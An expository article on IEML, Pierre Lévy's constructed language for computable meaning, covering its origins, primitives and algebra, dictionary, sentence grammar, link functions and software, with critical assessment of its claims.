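# IEML, Pierre Lévy's constructed language for computable meaning

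## The problem IEML was meant to solve, and its origins to 2011

IEML, short for Information Economy MetaLanguage, is a constructed language for labelling digital information. Its inventor, Pierre Lévy, is a French philosopher of digital culture who held a research chair at the University of Ottawa. All its words are built by fixed rules from six basic symbols, called primitives. Lévy wants a computer to be able to work out how two concepts relate from the spelling of their IEML expressions alone, while people read the same expressions in translation.

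Suppose a flood forces a town to open its school gymnasium to people who have lost their homes. The fire service lists the gymnasium in its database as "temporary accommodation", while a relief charity lists it in its own as "shelter, type 2". To find out how many beds the town has, someone must join the two databases. A program that compares the labels finds two different strings, and neither indicates that the categories overlap. Lévy gives disaster response as an example in *Semantic Computing with IEML* (2021), where he points out that services which must communicate in an emergency often use different classification schemes, even inside one administration.

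Lévy's argument relies on several computing terms. Metadata are data that describe other data. In an example from Lévy's essay *IEML* (2022), "employee name" and "salary" are metadata in a company database, while "Tremblay" and "65 K$ / year" are data. An ontology, in computing, is an explicit list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them (for example, a shelter is a kind of building, and a building has an address). A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as nodes with labelled links between them; Wikidata is a large open one. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, is a web standard for writing such facts as triples of subject, relation and object. URIs, or Uniform Resource Identifiers, are the unique names, often web addresses, that RDF uses for the things and relations in a triple.

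### Shared formats, separate concepts

If the fire service and the charity both export their records as RDF, any RDF program can read both files. Lévy accepts this but objects that the files still contain two categories with two URIs, and that a URI identifies a concept without showing how it relates to other concepts. A dictionary explains each word through other words, but Lévy says the ontologies of the Semantic Web (the project to make web data readable by programs) work as if every word were a proper noun.

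Lévy gave the fullest early version of this diagnosis in a 2007 article, *Opening the semantic space in the service of collective intelligence*, which offers two reasons why the web standards leave the problem unsolved. The first is notation. A reader can work out an unfamiliar number such as 4,072 from its digits and their positions, but can't work out what "shelter" means from its letters, because letters stand for sounds. RDF and its companion OWL, a language for writing ontologies, add computable logical relations between such strings, but the strings themselves remain opaque and vary across thousands of natural languages.

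The other reason is that ontologies are hierarchies, and people build hierarchies to suit their own work and philosophical commitments. Engineers have tried to get round this with upper ontologies, very general schemes that can organise many specialised ones. Lévy gives Cyc and SUMO as examples, but argues that there are several upper ontologies too, each with philosophical choices built in.

Veltman's *Syntactic and Semantic Interoperability* (2001), a paper first written for a meeting on the Dublin Core metadata standard, had already distinguished compatible formats from compatible concepts. Lévy added a remedy, a code for concepts that would connect ontologies. He meant it to complement the web standards, with IEML expressions placed inside their tags.

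The diagnosis is too strong in one respect. Lévy (2006) wrote in *IEML*, the first public description of the language, that computers could calculate relations between concepts only inside a single ontology. But OWL lets an engineer declare that a class in one ontology is equivalent to a class in another, and a program can then reason across both. The real difficulty is the labour of mapping. Twenty agencies that map their schemes onto one another pair by pair need up to 190 mappings, but only twenty translations if each translates into a common language. This saving is a decent argument for IEML, and the usual one for any bridge language.

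It depends, though, on the translators. Lévy says that each concept has only one expression in IEML. A grammar and a dictionary can ensure that a given expression has one reading, but not that the fire service's translator and the charity's translator, working separately, will choose the same expression for their two labels, or even closely related ones. Lévy partly concedes this in 2007, noting that the step from documents to IEML addresses may rest on agreement among human interpreters and is not always computable. An experiment would be needed to find out whether such people would agree.

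IEML also seems to involve many philosophical choices, since it has its own primitives and dictionary. Lévy answers that people can express any ontology in IEML, and that it is not itself a universal ontology. In *The Semantic Sphere 1*, Lévy (2011) admits that a universal code for meaning may call up images of totalitarianism, but argues that universal file formats for sound have not made music uniform. This is a fair reply to the fear of uniformity, but it does less to answer the charge of bias. A sound recorder measures air pressure, whereas nobody can measure a concept to find its proper place in a dictionary, so somebody has to decide where it goes.

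### Which kind of meaning

"Meaning" covers several things, and Lévy set out to formalise only one of them directly. *Semantic Computing with IEML* (2022), a keynote address that reuses the title of his 2021 essay, separates three kinds of semantics:

- Linguistic semantics concerns how the sense of an expression arises from its words, their relations to other words, and grammar.
- Referential semantics concerns what an expression picks out in the world, and so whether a statement is true.
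- Pragmatic semantics concerns what an utterance does in a social situation, as when somebody makes a promise or gives an order.

"Oaks are trees" needs only a linguistic relation, since it connects one word to another. "That tree in the yard is an oak" also needs a referential relation, because somebody has to look at the tree. Lévy adds that in a database, the relation between categories is linguistic, while the relation between a category and the data filed under it is referential.

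He chose the linguistic kind because he thinks the other two depend on it, since nobody can check whether the tree is an oak without knowing what "oak" means. His second reason follows from the diagnosis above. If the Semantic Web already has a rigid form of reference but lacks a common web of concepts, the web of concepts is the part to build. In *The Linguistic Roots of IEML* he goes further and calls the formalisation of linguistic semantics the key to formalising semantics in general. He argues there that users could describe their ways of referring, and the rules of their promises and contracts, in IEML itself, and that algorithms could then recognise the moves.

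That last step depends on somebody writing the descriptions. Even if both agencies coded their categories perfectly, a program could tell that "temporary accommodation" and "shelter, type 2" are the same or closely related concepts, but not that the two records describe the same gymnasium, so it might count the beds twice. To match the records, it would need addresses or a person who knows the town.

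### Combination and substitution

The words in "The nurse opened the clinic" combine in a certain order, with the nurse as the one who acts and the clinic as the thing acted on. Linguists call such a combination a syntagm. Words that could replace one another in a given place, such as "nurse", "doctor", "mayor" and "caretaker", form a paradigm. The choice of word in one place can limit the choices in another. For example, if "opened" becomes "bandaged", "the clinic" must change too. *IEML Paradigms* describes a sentence as a tree in which every node belongs to such a set of alternatives.

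Lévy credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with a mathematical account of how parts combine, and he presents IEML's mathematical account of paradigms, the sets of alternatives, as his own original contribution. The argument in *The Linguistic Roots of IEML* starts from Ferdinand de Saussure, a founder of modern linguistics, who held that the link between a word's form and its meaning is a convention, and that a meaning is a position in a system of differences. If the link is conventional, a designer can choose forms that obey strict rules and assign meanings so that whenever two forms differ in a regular way, their meanings differ in a matching way. A program that manipulates the forms then manipulates the meanings as well.

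For example, a toy code (not IEML) could use the first character for a field, H for health and T for teaching, and the second for an aspect, 1 for a person and 2 for a place. H1 would then mean "nurse", H2 "clinic", T1 "teacher" and T2 "school". A program could get from "nurse" to "clinic", and from "teacher" to "school", by changing 1 to 2. It would need no stored link between those words, whereas English spelling has no equivalent rule.

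"Computable semantics" is therefore a fairly modest claim that a program can recover the relations the dictionary's maker put there. Lévy acknowledged this in *Un programme de recherche pour l'économie de l'information* (2006), writing that the calculations matter only so far as symmetries between forms correspond to agreed symmetries between meanings, and that much of the difficulty of creating IEML lay in making the two match. Place-value numerals also rely on a designed match between form and meaning, and they are enormously useful. But which number follows 4,072 is a matter of fact, and it's much less clear that there is a correct answer to which concept stands to "school" as "clinic" stands to "nurse".

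### The Leibniz precedent

Lévy places himself in a line that begins with G. W. Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician. He had attended the seminars of the philosopher Michel Serres, who wrote a thesis on Leibniz. Leibniz planned what he called a universal characteristic, a code that would let a machine manipulate concepts. He assigned prime numbers to primitive concepts and multiplied them to build composite ones. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", understood as a rational animal, is 6. A machine can then confirm that humans are animals by checking that 2 divides 6, without any other information about humans or animals.

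The scheme was unwieldy and had no lasting success. In *The IEML Metalanguage*, a chapter of the 2011 book, Lévy concludes from it that calculability is not enough, because the code must also make the automatic manipulation of concepts useful. For this reason he worked to arrange words in regular tables, whereas a system of primes offers only a long list of numbers.

The clearest formal difference between IEML and Leibniz's arithmetic is that IEML gives each component a fixed role, and changing the order changes the meaning. In Leibniz's arithmetic, a product of primes records which concepts were combined but not the role of each, because two times three equals three times two. In an early example from Lévy, Society enveloping Memory yields History and Memory enveloping Society yields Tradition, whereas Leibniz's arithmetic would give both combinations the same number.

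They also differ over the purpose of calculation. Leibniz hoped that people in dispute could calculate who was right. *The Linguistic Roots of IEML* rejects the goal of a language of truth in favour of a language of clarity. An IEML expression can be well formed and still describe something false. Lévy directs the remark at Ludwig Wittgenstein's early work, not at Leibniz, but it separates IEML from both.

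### From a hint in 1994 to the book of 2011

Nearly all of the project's history comes from Lévy himself, and his accounts begin at different points. In 2006, he traced the idea to the late 1980s, when he wanted a technology that would link all possible concepts in one calculable network without privileging any of them. *History*, a page on the website of the company he later founded, begins with his book *Collective Intelligence*, first published in French in 1994. The two accounts are compatible. The book mentions a coming "over-language" but gives no usable grammar for it, and Lévy later explained the mention as a secret reference to work he had no guarantee of finishing.

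Through the 1990s Lévy combined icons in spreadsheets and drawing programs, avoiding letters to escape the habits of the languages he knew. In 2002 he obtained the Canada Research Chair in Collective Intelligence at Ottawa, a federally funded post that let him work on the project full time. (*History* dates the chair from 2002 to 2016, but says he left the university in 2014.) At that point he imagined something like a system of postal codes for the main regions of meaning, and only gradually moved towards a language with nouns, verbs, cases and prepositions. He replaced the icons with letters because future users would have keyboards.

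According to a description from May 2006, IEML then had five of its six primitives and a dictionary of a few hundred entries, and its editing and indexing tools were prototypes or plans. Lévy called it no more than a research programme. He wanted to address digital data by meaning, give the human sciences a common notation, and use both to inform the governance of human development. He left out the natural sciences, arguing that they already had their own coordinates and units. In a companion article from the same period, he proposed an open-source search engine as the first half of the programme. By 2007 he listed BIREME, a health information centre in Brazil, as a member of the IEML initiative, though membership is weak evidence of use.

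Michel Biezunski and Steve Newcomb, the inventors of Topic Maps (a standard for organising information by subject), programmed IEML's first dictionary and parser. The parser checks whether an expression obeys the grammar and breaks it into its parts. The first stable version of the dictionary and parser appeared in 2009. Lévy began to formalise the mathematics in 2003 and finished in 2010, with help from Andrew Roczniak, an engineer whose thesis Lévy co-supervised.

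*The Semantic Sphere 1* followed in 2011. It mostly justifies IEML, presenting a philosophy of information, a model of human cognition, and a general account of how the language would fit into both. Lévy describes his contribution as the mathematical syntax and the initial core of the dictionary. He also promises technical and philosophical arguments, and what he believes is a mathematical proof, that a new possibility is opening for the human mind.

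The formal result he states in the introduction is narrower. A finite automaton, a very simple kind of abstract machine, can generate and recognise every valid IEML expression, and the number of expressions with distinct meanings is finite, though larger than the number of photons in the universe. But a finite automaton can do the same for any finite set of strings, including the headwords in an English dictionary. The result means that a machine can check whether an expression is well formed, but it doesn't show whether the meanings correspond to the forms. That depends on IEML's dictionary, and Lévy left the full explanation of the symbols, along with the mathematics of the links between concepts, for a second volume.

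Lévy left the rest to linguists, who would have to enrich the language, engineers, who would have to write and maintain the tools, and a critical mass of users, who would have to adopt them. Vice's *How the Internet’s Collective Human Intelligence Could Outsmart AI*, a report from the years when Lévy held the chair, gave a simpler account, in which he had done the mathematics and annotated the entire French dictionary, and only the coding was left. But the project also needed linguists and users, a parser had been running since 2009, and as late as 2022 Lévy put the IEML dictionary at about three thousand words.

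## From six primitives to a dictionary of 3,000 words

The IEML dictionary grows out of six symbols, each with a capital letter and a broad meaning:

- E, emptiness, covers absence, silence and zero.
- U, virtual, covers what is abstract, potential or immaterial.
- A, actual, covers what is concrete and has a place and a date.
- S, sign, covers codes, messages, documents and knowledge.
- B, being, covers anything that can interpret a sign (a person, a group, an animal, even a machine) and, by extension, minds, emotions and societies.
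- T, thing, covers what a sign is about and, by extension, bodies, tools and power.

Lévy arranges the six primitives in a group of one (E), a group of two (U and A) and a group of three (S, B and T). The grouping matters at least as much as the meanings. According to *Semantic primitives*, a page from Intlekt, the company Lévy later founded, he wanted as few basic units as possible, to keep the language easy to compute. But he also needed about 3,000 words, and six letters with fixed meanings couldn't supply them. So he gave each letter both a meaning of its own and a position in its group that can hold other contents. S, B and T usually stand for sign, being and thing, but elsewhere they can mark future, present and past, or left, centre and right.

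Because of this flexibility, a program that finds S in two expressions can't infer that both concern signs. In one of them, S may only mark the first of three places. Intlekt's *Reading Instructions for Tables* confirms that the letters inside a concept mainly represent positions. A shared letter is therefore good evidence of shared meaning within a table, but much weaker between tables.

### Addition and multiplication

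Lévy builds words with two operations. Addition, written ⊕, gathers alternatives into a set, so S ⊕ B ⊕ T means the set of sign, being and thing. The order of the members doesn't matter, and IEML sorts them into a standard order so that each set has only one spelling. Four sums have their own capital letters: O for U ⊕ A, M for S ⊕ B ⊕ T, F ("fullness") for those five primitives together, and I for all six. Together with the six primitives, this makes ten capital letters.

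Multiplication, written ⊗, puts items into three ordered places, which Lévy named substance, attribute and mode in homage to Spinoza. Order matters here, so S in substance with B in attribute is a different word from B in substance with S in attribute. Every place must contain something, so E fills any place the writer doesn't need, much as the zero in 4,072 keeps the 4 in the thousands column.

The two operations interact as they do in school algebra, where 2 × (3 + 4) equals 2 × 3 plus 2 × 4. Intlekt's *The Construction of Words* calls multiplication distributive over addition, which means, for instance, that:

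S ⊗ (U ⊕ A) ⊗ E = (S ⊗ U ⊗ E) ⊕ (S ⊗ A ⊗ E)

This formula produces two expressions that differ only in their attribute. A sum in one place gives a row of alternatives like this one, and sums in two places give a grid. These rows and grids are IEML's word paradigms, the sets of alternatives that Lévy wanted to treat mathematically.

Multiplication also raises the result by one layer. The primitives form layer 0, three of them make a layer-1 expression, three layer-1 expressions make a layer-2 expression, and so on up to layer 6. A punctuation mark closes each item and identifies its layer:

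| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | : | . | - | ' | , | _ | ; |

In U:S:E:. the three colons close three primitives, and the full stop closes the layer-1 expression they form. A writer can drop a final E (emptiness) and write U:S:. without losing information, because the marks still show each item's place. A writer can multiply only items of the same layer. To combine a lower-layer item with a higher one, the writer must first raise it to the higher layer by multiplying it by emptiness. IEML's *Dictionary reference*, part of the software documentation, lists a function for this.

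The number of possible expressions rises very fast with each layer. Even without sums, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 sequences at layer 1 and about ten million at layer 2, and a layer-6 sequence contains 729 primitives. Lévy has put only about three thousand expressions in the dictionary, to keep it manageable for people and machines. Somebody has to choose which expressions become words and what they mean, because the two operations determine only what can be a word.

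### The twenty-five letters

The first large paradigm pairs each of the five non-empty primitives with itself and the other four. Its formula, F ⊗ F ⊗ E, has five options for the substance, five for the attribute and an empty mode, which makes 25 combinations. Since F contains a group of two and a group of three, the 25 fall into blocks of 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 3 = 6, 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 × 3 = 9. Lévy had already set out these blocks in 2006.

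Long strings of capitals are hard to read, so each combination has a lower-case abbreviation. Lévy calls all 25 of them letters, although four have two characters. In this table, the row gives the substance and the column gives the attribute:

| | U | A | S | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | wo: orient | wa: act | y: know | o: want | e: be able |
| A | wu: perceive | we: appear | u: say | a: commit | i: do |
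| S | j: idea | g: message | s: reflection | b: language | t: memory |
| B | h: subject | c: individual | k: society | m: emotion | n: world |
| T | p: object | x: body | d: truth | f: life | l: space |

Intlekt's *IEML Lower-Case Letters and their Dialectics* gives a reason for every cell. In the block of nine at the bottom right, signs that combine with signs produce reasoning and imagination, so the cell is called "reflection". A sign that reaches a being who understands it is "language", and a sign inscribed in a thing is "memory". Beings who unite around signs, such as flags, laws and contracts, form a "society". Beings who turn towards other beings feel "emotion", and beings who name, value and work on things make a "world". A thing that a sign describes correctly gives "truth", matter that comes to support a living subject gives "life", and things in relation to other things give "space".

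One block of six holds actions (know, want, be able, say, commit, do), and the other holds what Intlekt calls actors (idea, message, subject, individual, object, body). The remaining four describe a cycle in which somebody orients themselves, acts, and perceives the new situation that appears.

Intlekt also points out that reversing the order of the primitives in an action gives a related actor. "Know" is U then S, and "idea" is S then U. Likewise, "say" becomes "message", "want" becomes "subject", "commit" becomes "individual", "be able" becomes "object" and "do" becomes "body".

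These six pairs are a good test of what the calculation delivers, because their formal relation is identical but their relation in meaning varies. A message is what somebody says, but an individual is the one who commits, and it's hard to see how an object is either the one who is able or what they are able to do. The relation in meaning is looser still in the block of nine, where reversal turns "memory" into "truth" and "world" into "life". A program could find every reversed pair without error, but it would have to give them all the same label.

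### From letters to words

Letters combine into words at the next layer by the same method. The human-development table, which Lévy uses as his main worked example in *Semantic Computing with IEML*, has this formula:

(s ⊕ b ⊕ t ⊕ k ⊕ m ⊕ n ⊕ d ⊕ f ⊕ l) ⊗ (y ⊕ o ⊕ e ⊕ u ⊕ a ⊕ i) ⊗ E

The nine letters from sign, being and thing form the rows of a table and the six actions form its columns, giving 54 words. Intlekt's *Transversal Concepts* explains the columns as kinds of knowledge (y), values and desires (o), skills (e), signs (u), social roles (a), and tools or technical functions (i). The action "know" becomes "knowledge", for example, and "do" becomes "tools".

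The word k.i.- means "gift". Its substance is k (society) and its attribute is i (doing). Written out in primitives, it is B:S:E:.A:T:E:.E:E:E:.- (nine primitives in three groups; the last group is empty). Intlekt explains that gifts build social bonds through a material act. The word for "economic good", k.i.-k.i.-', uses "gift" as both substance and attribute one layer higher, to suggest an economy that develops out of gift exchange.

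If a program holds the attribute at a and lets the substance vary, it extracts one column of the table, which contains nine social roles:

| Word | Row | Social role |
|---|---|---|
| s.a.- | reflection | interpreter |
| b.a.- | language | storyteller |
| t.a.- | memory | scribe |
| k.a.- | society | chief |
| m.a.- | emotion | parent |
| n.a.- | world | judge |
| d.a.- | truth | researcher |
| f.a.- | life | healer |
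| l.a.- | space | guardian |

The program can do this without a stored list of social roles. Another paradigm multiplies the nine roles by themselves to give 81 more.

Tables at higher layers can also use the mode. In part of the paradigm for scientific disciplines, the substance distinguishes philosophy, communication and history; the attribute distinguishes science, politics, economy, communication, sociology and technology; and the mode is s.y.- in every cell. All the history words begin with t, the letter for memory. But o, which marked values in the human-development table, marks politics here, and e marks economy instead of skills. The connection between wanting, values and politics is visible, but probably only after somebody has pointed it out.

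### The dictionary

The finished dictionary has about 3,000 words in 120 paradigms, on subjects including climates, animals and plants, countries, body parts, calendar units, complex feelings and personality types. The paradigms vary greatly in size. The one for scientific disciplines, which also covers their objects of study and specialists, has 392 words, about 13 per cent of the dictionary. Some paradigms have parallel structures. For example, Intlekt's *Humanities and social sciences* pairs a table of social roles with a table of corresponding institutions.

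Intlekt's *IEML Grammar* explains that each word belongs to exactly one root paradigm. A root paradigm may contain smaller ones, so "healer" can appear both in the full human-development table and in the column of social roles. Intlekt's *Theoretical Principles* adds that the dictionary contains no synonyms or homonyms. Readers see the words in translation, and Lévy's *Semantics, artificial intelligence and collective intelligence* (2022) listed only French and English translations "so far".

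Other sources give different totals. *IEML*, a page for an older version of the software, lists about 3,500 words, and *IEML grammar short version* (Lévy, 2020) gives about 5,000 "elements". These are probably counts of different editions of the dictionary. The older software has layers numbered from 0 to 7, one more than IEML now has, and combines words into "topics", "facts" and "theories", units that Lévy later replaced. In 2020, Lévy used "element" for what he now calls a word, and "word" for a combination of elements.

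Lévy argued in 2020 that interoperability comes from everyone sharing one set of elements with fixed meanings, so the changes matter for users. An agency that labelled its records with one edition would have to check that the next edition still included the words it had used.

The older software page also gives three rules for admitting words. A new word's meaning must not already be in the dictionary or be expressible by combining existing words. A paradigm must cover its concept as broadly as possible. A word must contain the meanings of the three more abstract words that form it. On this basis, the page calls the meanings "conventional but not arbitrary".

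The later dictionary probably doesn't follow the ban on meanings that users could compose. A user could presumably build "sociologist" from other concepts, since it means a specialist in sociology, but the paradigm of disciplines lists specialists separately. Lévy may have preferred a complete table to a minimal vocabulary, which would be a sensible reason to depart from the rule.

### What the 2015 proof covers

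*IEML Grammar* (2015), which Lévy wrote with Andrew Roczniak's support, was the first formal description of the language. Its fifth chapter covers the algebra of words, in which addition and three-place multiplication operate on the six-symbol alphabet. According to *History*, the document also contains a proof that the semantic relationships within the metalanguage are computable. (The web page of the same title is a separate, much shorter text.)

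The proof covers only internal relations, those between one IEML expression and another. For example, a program can work out from spelling alone that "healer" and "scribe" share an attribute, that one set of words contains another, or that "idea" reverses "know". The proof doesn't cover how k.i.- relates to the English word "gift", or how "gift" relates to an actual present. It also describes an earlier version of the language. Lévy wrote in 2019 that IEML had since evolved beyond the document, though Intlekt still cites it for the algebra of words.

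### Why these six?

Lévy says he collected the primitives from old traditions rather than inventing them. Intlekt traces sign, being and thing to Aristotle, who distinguished the spoken or written symbol, the state of mind and the thing meant. Medieval philosophers had the triad of *vox*, *conceptus* and *res*, which the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce refined in the nineteenth century. For virtual and actual, Intlekt cites Plato's intelligible and tangible worlds, Descartes's thought and extension, and yang and yin.

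Although many thinkers have found such distinctions useful, Intlekt's own examples raise doubts about whether they sort concepts reliably. Intlekt assigns pragmatics, the effect of an utterance in a social context, to "thing", although its definition of "being" includes people, their relationships and societies. Lévy says the triad is highly relative. One person can count as a sign when carrying a message, as a being when taking part in a conversation, and as a thing when other people are talking about them. That is reasonable as philosophy, but it means two people can classify the same concept differently without either being wrong.

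The meanings in the cells are open to a stronger objection. The formula guarantees that k.i.- exists and that it combines society with doing, but "tax", "ritual" and "public works" fit that description about as well as "gift", the meaning Lévy chose. Similarly, "judge" is in the row for "world", but a reader might have looked for it under "truth", or under "society", since Intlekt's explanation of "society" mentions obedience to the law. In 2006 Lévy described the dictionary's entries as following the symmetries as far as possible, which concedes that the fit is approximate. Without the French and English, nobody could recover "gift" from its place in the table, although Intlekt says that a network of relations inside the dictionary defines the words, not some arbitrary translation.

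In a reply quoted in a wiki entry titled *IEML*, Lévy grants that he could have chosen other primitives and that the first multiplications would then have produced other concepts. His aim was to find a set of notions that points in every direction of meaning and can generate many others, not to demonstrate indisputable truths. He adds that languages can't avoid being conventional.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof that there are exactly six primitives, since English speakers don't have to justify the word "gift" either. But it isn't enough to defend IEML, because any consistent assignment of meanings would be equally conventional, even one that Lévy had shuffled at random. His dictionary is better than the shuffled one only if people find that words in the same row or column belong together. An experimenter could test this by blanking out some cells, showing volunteers the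 rest of the table, and seeing how often they pick the right word for each gap from a list.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka instead searches natural languages for semantic primes, meanings so simple that no other words can define them. The older software page, which compares IEML with her theory, gives the number of primes as 61. According to *Bad arguments*, a defence of semantic primitives by one of her supporters, her work differs from earlier philosophical attempts because it involves intensive descriptive research on a wide range of languages. Her list can therefore turn out to be wrong. If linguists found a language with no way to express "want", she would have to explain the case or drop the prime, whereas no discovery about any language could count against Lévy's six primitives in the same way.

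Wierzbicka and Lévy also disagree about which concepts are simple. "Know", "want", "can", "say" and "do" are all primes for Wierzbicka, whereas in IEML each is a compound of two more abstract primitives. Wierzbicka uses her primes to write definitions, and a reader who knows the primes should be able to understand a word from its definition. In IEML, combining virtual and sign gives "know" an address in a table rather than a definition of this kind, and a reader has to know already what knowing is to see why Lévy put it there.

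## Sentences, links and software, 2016 to 2022

A single dictionary word, such as "healer", can label a record. Most labels are more specific, like "temporary accommodation for flood victims", and users have to compose them from the dictionary's 3,000 words. Lévy changed the rules for composing them several times between 2016 and 2022.

The earliest of these rules with public software behind them are in a library for the programming language Python, which the engineer Louis van Beurden developed. Ecosyste.ms' *IEMLdev/ieml*, a catalogue entry for the library's code repository, gives 10 March 2016 as its creation date and GPL-3.0 as its licence. Under that licence anyone may use and change the code, provided they pass on the same rights with any version they distribute. The introduction that IEMLdev, the project's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, supplies with the library describes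 five kinds of expression. All five go by the name USL, or Uniform Semantic Locator, because Lévy wants each expression to work as the address of a concept:

- A word is an entry in the dictionary.
- A topic joins words into a root and a modifying part, and stands for a subject or a process.
- A fact is a tree of topics, and stands for an event or a description.
- A theory is a tree of facts with causal, temporal or logical links between them.
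- A text is a set of topics, facts and theories.

A programmer builds a fact from triples of topics. In *ieml research program in 2019*, Lévy (2019) describes the first item in such a triple as a starting point, the second as an end point, and the third as the connection between them. To encode "the nurse opened the clinic", the programmer would connect "open" to "nurse" through a third item meaning something like "agent", and "open" to "clinic" through another. This structure is close to an RDF triple, and the programmer must choose the connecting item each time.

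### When the grammar changed

The names of the units changed so often that it's easy to mistake one version of IEML for another:

| Date | Units above the basic dictionary entries |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | word, sentence, super-sentence, text, hypertext |
| February 2018 | topic, fact, theory, text |
| April 2019 | character, word, sentence, super-sentence, text |
| July 2020 | word, sentence, text |

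The first row comes from *Implementation of the artificial natural language IEML*, an entry in PyPI, Python's public package index, and the second from the package description *IEML*. In April 2019, Lévy was still building sentences from triples and wrote that no tools yet existed for creating them. By July 2020, in *A Scientific Language*, he had replaced the triples with a tree of nine fixed roles, so the main change came somewhere in those fifteen months. The punctuation that now marks the parts of a sentence came later and was in place by October 2022, when he published the text of his keynote.

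The grammar changed while the library was being developed. Intlekt's *USL Object Reference*, which documents the later code, describes a "word" as a tree of smaller units in marked positions, which seems to match what Lévy was calling a sentence in 2020. IEMLdev's introduction opens with an expression in the newer notation, then teaches topics, facts and theories from the older grammar.

PyPI's *Python implementation of the artificial natural language IEML*, from April 2018, gives the dictionary 5,000 terms, of which 3,500 are words. This distinction explains one of the conflicting counts of the dictionary. The other 1,500 terms are presumably sets of words, such as rows and whole tables.

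### Nine roles

Lévy adapted the roles from Lucien Tesnière, a French linguist who compared a sentence to a small drama, with the verb as the action and the actors and circumstances around it. In Intlekt's *Sentences*, the verb (or the main noun, if the expression is a noun phrase) goes in the root. The initiator is roughly the grammatical subject, the interactant the object, and the recipient whoever receives or suffers the action. "Cause" also covers instruments and relations such as "part of". The other four of the nine roles are time, place, intention and manner. A writer must fill the root but may leave any other role empty.

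Four marks identify the parts. A hash (#) introduces a concept, which can be a dictionary word or another sentence. A tilde (~) introduces an inflection, such as present tense or plural, and a star (*) introduces a preposition, such as "before" or "in". An ampersand (&) introduces a junction, such as "and" or "because", with the joined items in square brackets. *Semantic Computing with IEML* counts 80 inflections, 131 prepositions and 29 junctions. An exclamation mark can shift the emphasis from the root to another role.

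Lévy's standard example describes a mother at home who tells her child a story before bedtime. English labels stand in for the IEML words:

| Role | Content | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Root | `~indicative ~present #storytelling` | tells |
| 1 Initiator | `~defined ~feminine #mom` | the mother |
| 2 Interactant | `~defined #storytelling` | the story |
| 3 Recipient | `~defined ~feminine #child` | to the girl |
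| 4 Cause | `*instrument ~defined #book` | using the book |
| 5 Time | `*before #sleep` | before sleep |
| 6 Place | `*in ~defined #house` | in the house |
| 7 Intention | `*colored by feeling #love` | with love |
| 8 Manner | `*with &and [~plural #happy smile ~plural #caress]` | with happy smiles and caresses |

The root and the interactant both contain the concept of storytelling. A program can use the concept's inflections and role to identify it as an action in the root and a thing in the interactant, so IEML doesn't need separate entries for "tell" and "story".

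Lévy insists that the English sentence is a literary translation of the IEML one, not its source. The two don't match very well. His English has joyful laughter where the IEML has smiles and caresses, and it makes the child the mother's own where the IEML has only a definite, female child. The IEML's time role also doesn't identify who is about to sleep. A writer could fix this last problem by nesting a small sentence there, with "sleep" as its root and the child as its initiator. But the nesting is optional, and a program comparing the versions with and without it would find two different expressions.

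The roles leave other choices open. A second writer might put "read" in the root and the book in the interactant, or put love under manner. In an example from 2020, Robert gives Mary a present for her birthday, and Lévy files the birthday under causality, though another writer could reasonably file it under time. Fixed roles make sentences much easier to compare than free triples, but only when the writers have made the same decisions.

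### Many links from one rule

A link in IEML is a sentence with gaps, whereas an ordinary knowledge graph stores each link as a record. Intlekt's *Relations* has a link for "B is a mediator between A and C". The sentence's root is "to act as an intermediary", its initiator is a word B, and its place role is "between" a word A and a word C. The gaps are in angle brackets, which IEML also uses for proper names, numbers and other items that aren't general concepts.

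This sentence can create links only after somebody writes a function for it. The function specifies which expressions may fill each gap (usually the members of one paradigm) and which conditions their contents must meet, combined with AND, OR and NOT. The program then searches the paradigm, fills the gaps wherever the conditions hold, and adds the links. In this example, it links "at the center" to "left" and "right" as an intermediate between them, and does the same for "at the same level" with "above" and "below".

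The keynote gives a simpler example, "A is the contrary of B". A table might contain ten pairs of opposites whose members are identical except that one has S where the other has T. One function that tests for this difference would create all ten links, including the one between "to the right" and "to the left". If the author has declared the relation symmetrical, a program can also read each link backwards.

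Restricting the function to a suitable paradigm is essential. IEMLdev's introduction shows that changing s to d turns "up" into "down", but in the dictionary's table of social roles the same change turns "interpreter" (s.a.-) into "researcher" (d.a.-), which are not contraries. A person has to recognise that a table's two ends are opposites and write this down once, and the program then applies it throughout the table. This saves labour. Programmers can already generate links in bulk from an ordinary database, but they need stored properties to search on, whereas a well-built IEML expression has those properties in its spelling.

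Sentences can also form tables. The author keeps some roles constant and lists alternatives in up to three others. *IEML Paradigms* illustrates this with an ontology of mental health that Lévy built. Its root is "perception problems". The initiator has five options (hypersensitivity, disability, pain, illusions and hallucinations) and the interactant has six (hearing, sight, smell, taste, touch and cenesthesia, the sense of one's own body from within). The program combines them into a table of thirty cells. For example, hallucination with hearing gives auditory hallucination, and disability with sight gives blindness or poor vision.

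An author can nest one table inside another by turning an option into a constant. For example, "personal memory" is one of five options in the ontology's most general table. In the next table it is the constant, and the options are consciousness, intermediate memory and long-term memory. Lévy then makes long-term memory the constant and divides it into declarative and non-declarative memory.

The method produces thirty cells from eleven entries and one formula, but it produces them whether or not there is anything to put in them. It isn't obvious what pain in the sense of smell would be, or whether a clinician would want a category for it. The roles also lose much of their meaning here. A hallucination doesn't initiate a perception problem in the way a mother initiates storytelling, and Lévy seems to be using "initiator" as a name for the rows. A program that relied on role 1 to find the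 agents in IEML sentences would wrongly include hallucinations.

### What is public and what still runs

The Python library contains a parser and functions for dictionary relations, similarity and tables. A separate database holds translations, comments and tags in English and French. According to IEMLdev, this database is normative, meaning that it fixes how people should interpret each expression. This is sensible, but it is in some tension with the claim on the same page that IEML identifies concepts without reference to anything outside its grammar and dictionary.

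The translations are stored in Git, which programmers use to track versions of files. In 2019 Lévy planned for groups of experts to develop their own vocabularies as separate branches and merge them into the main one after discussion. He wrote that merged material would be free for everyone under the General Public License. But the database's catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *IEMLdev / ieml-language*, lists no licence, which leaves outsiders unsure how they may use the database.

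The most complete tool is the online editor of 2022. *History* credits van Beurden with the back end and Thibault Friedrich with the front end. The editor contains the full dictionary and a new C++ parser, and it displays paradigms as tables. Lévy wrote in July 2022 that IEML had an open-source parser. This is true of the Python parser, but the C++ one seems to have no public repository. The last change to the public library dates from March 2021, before the new editor existed.

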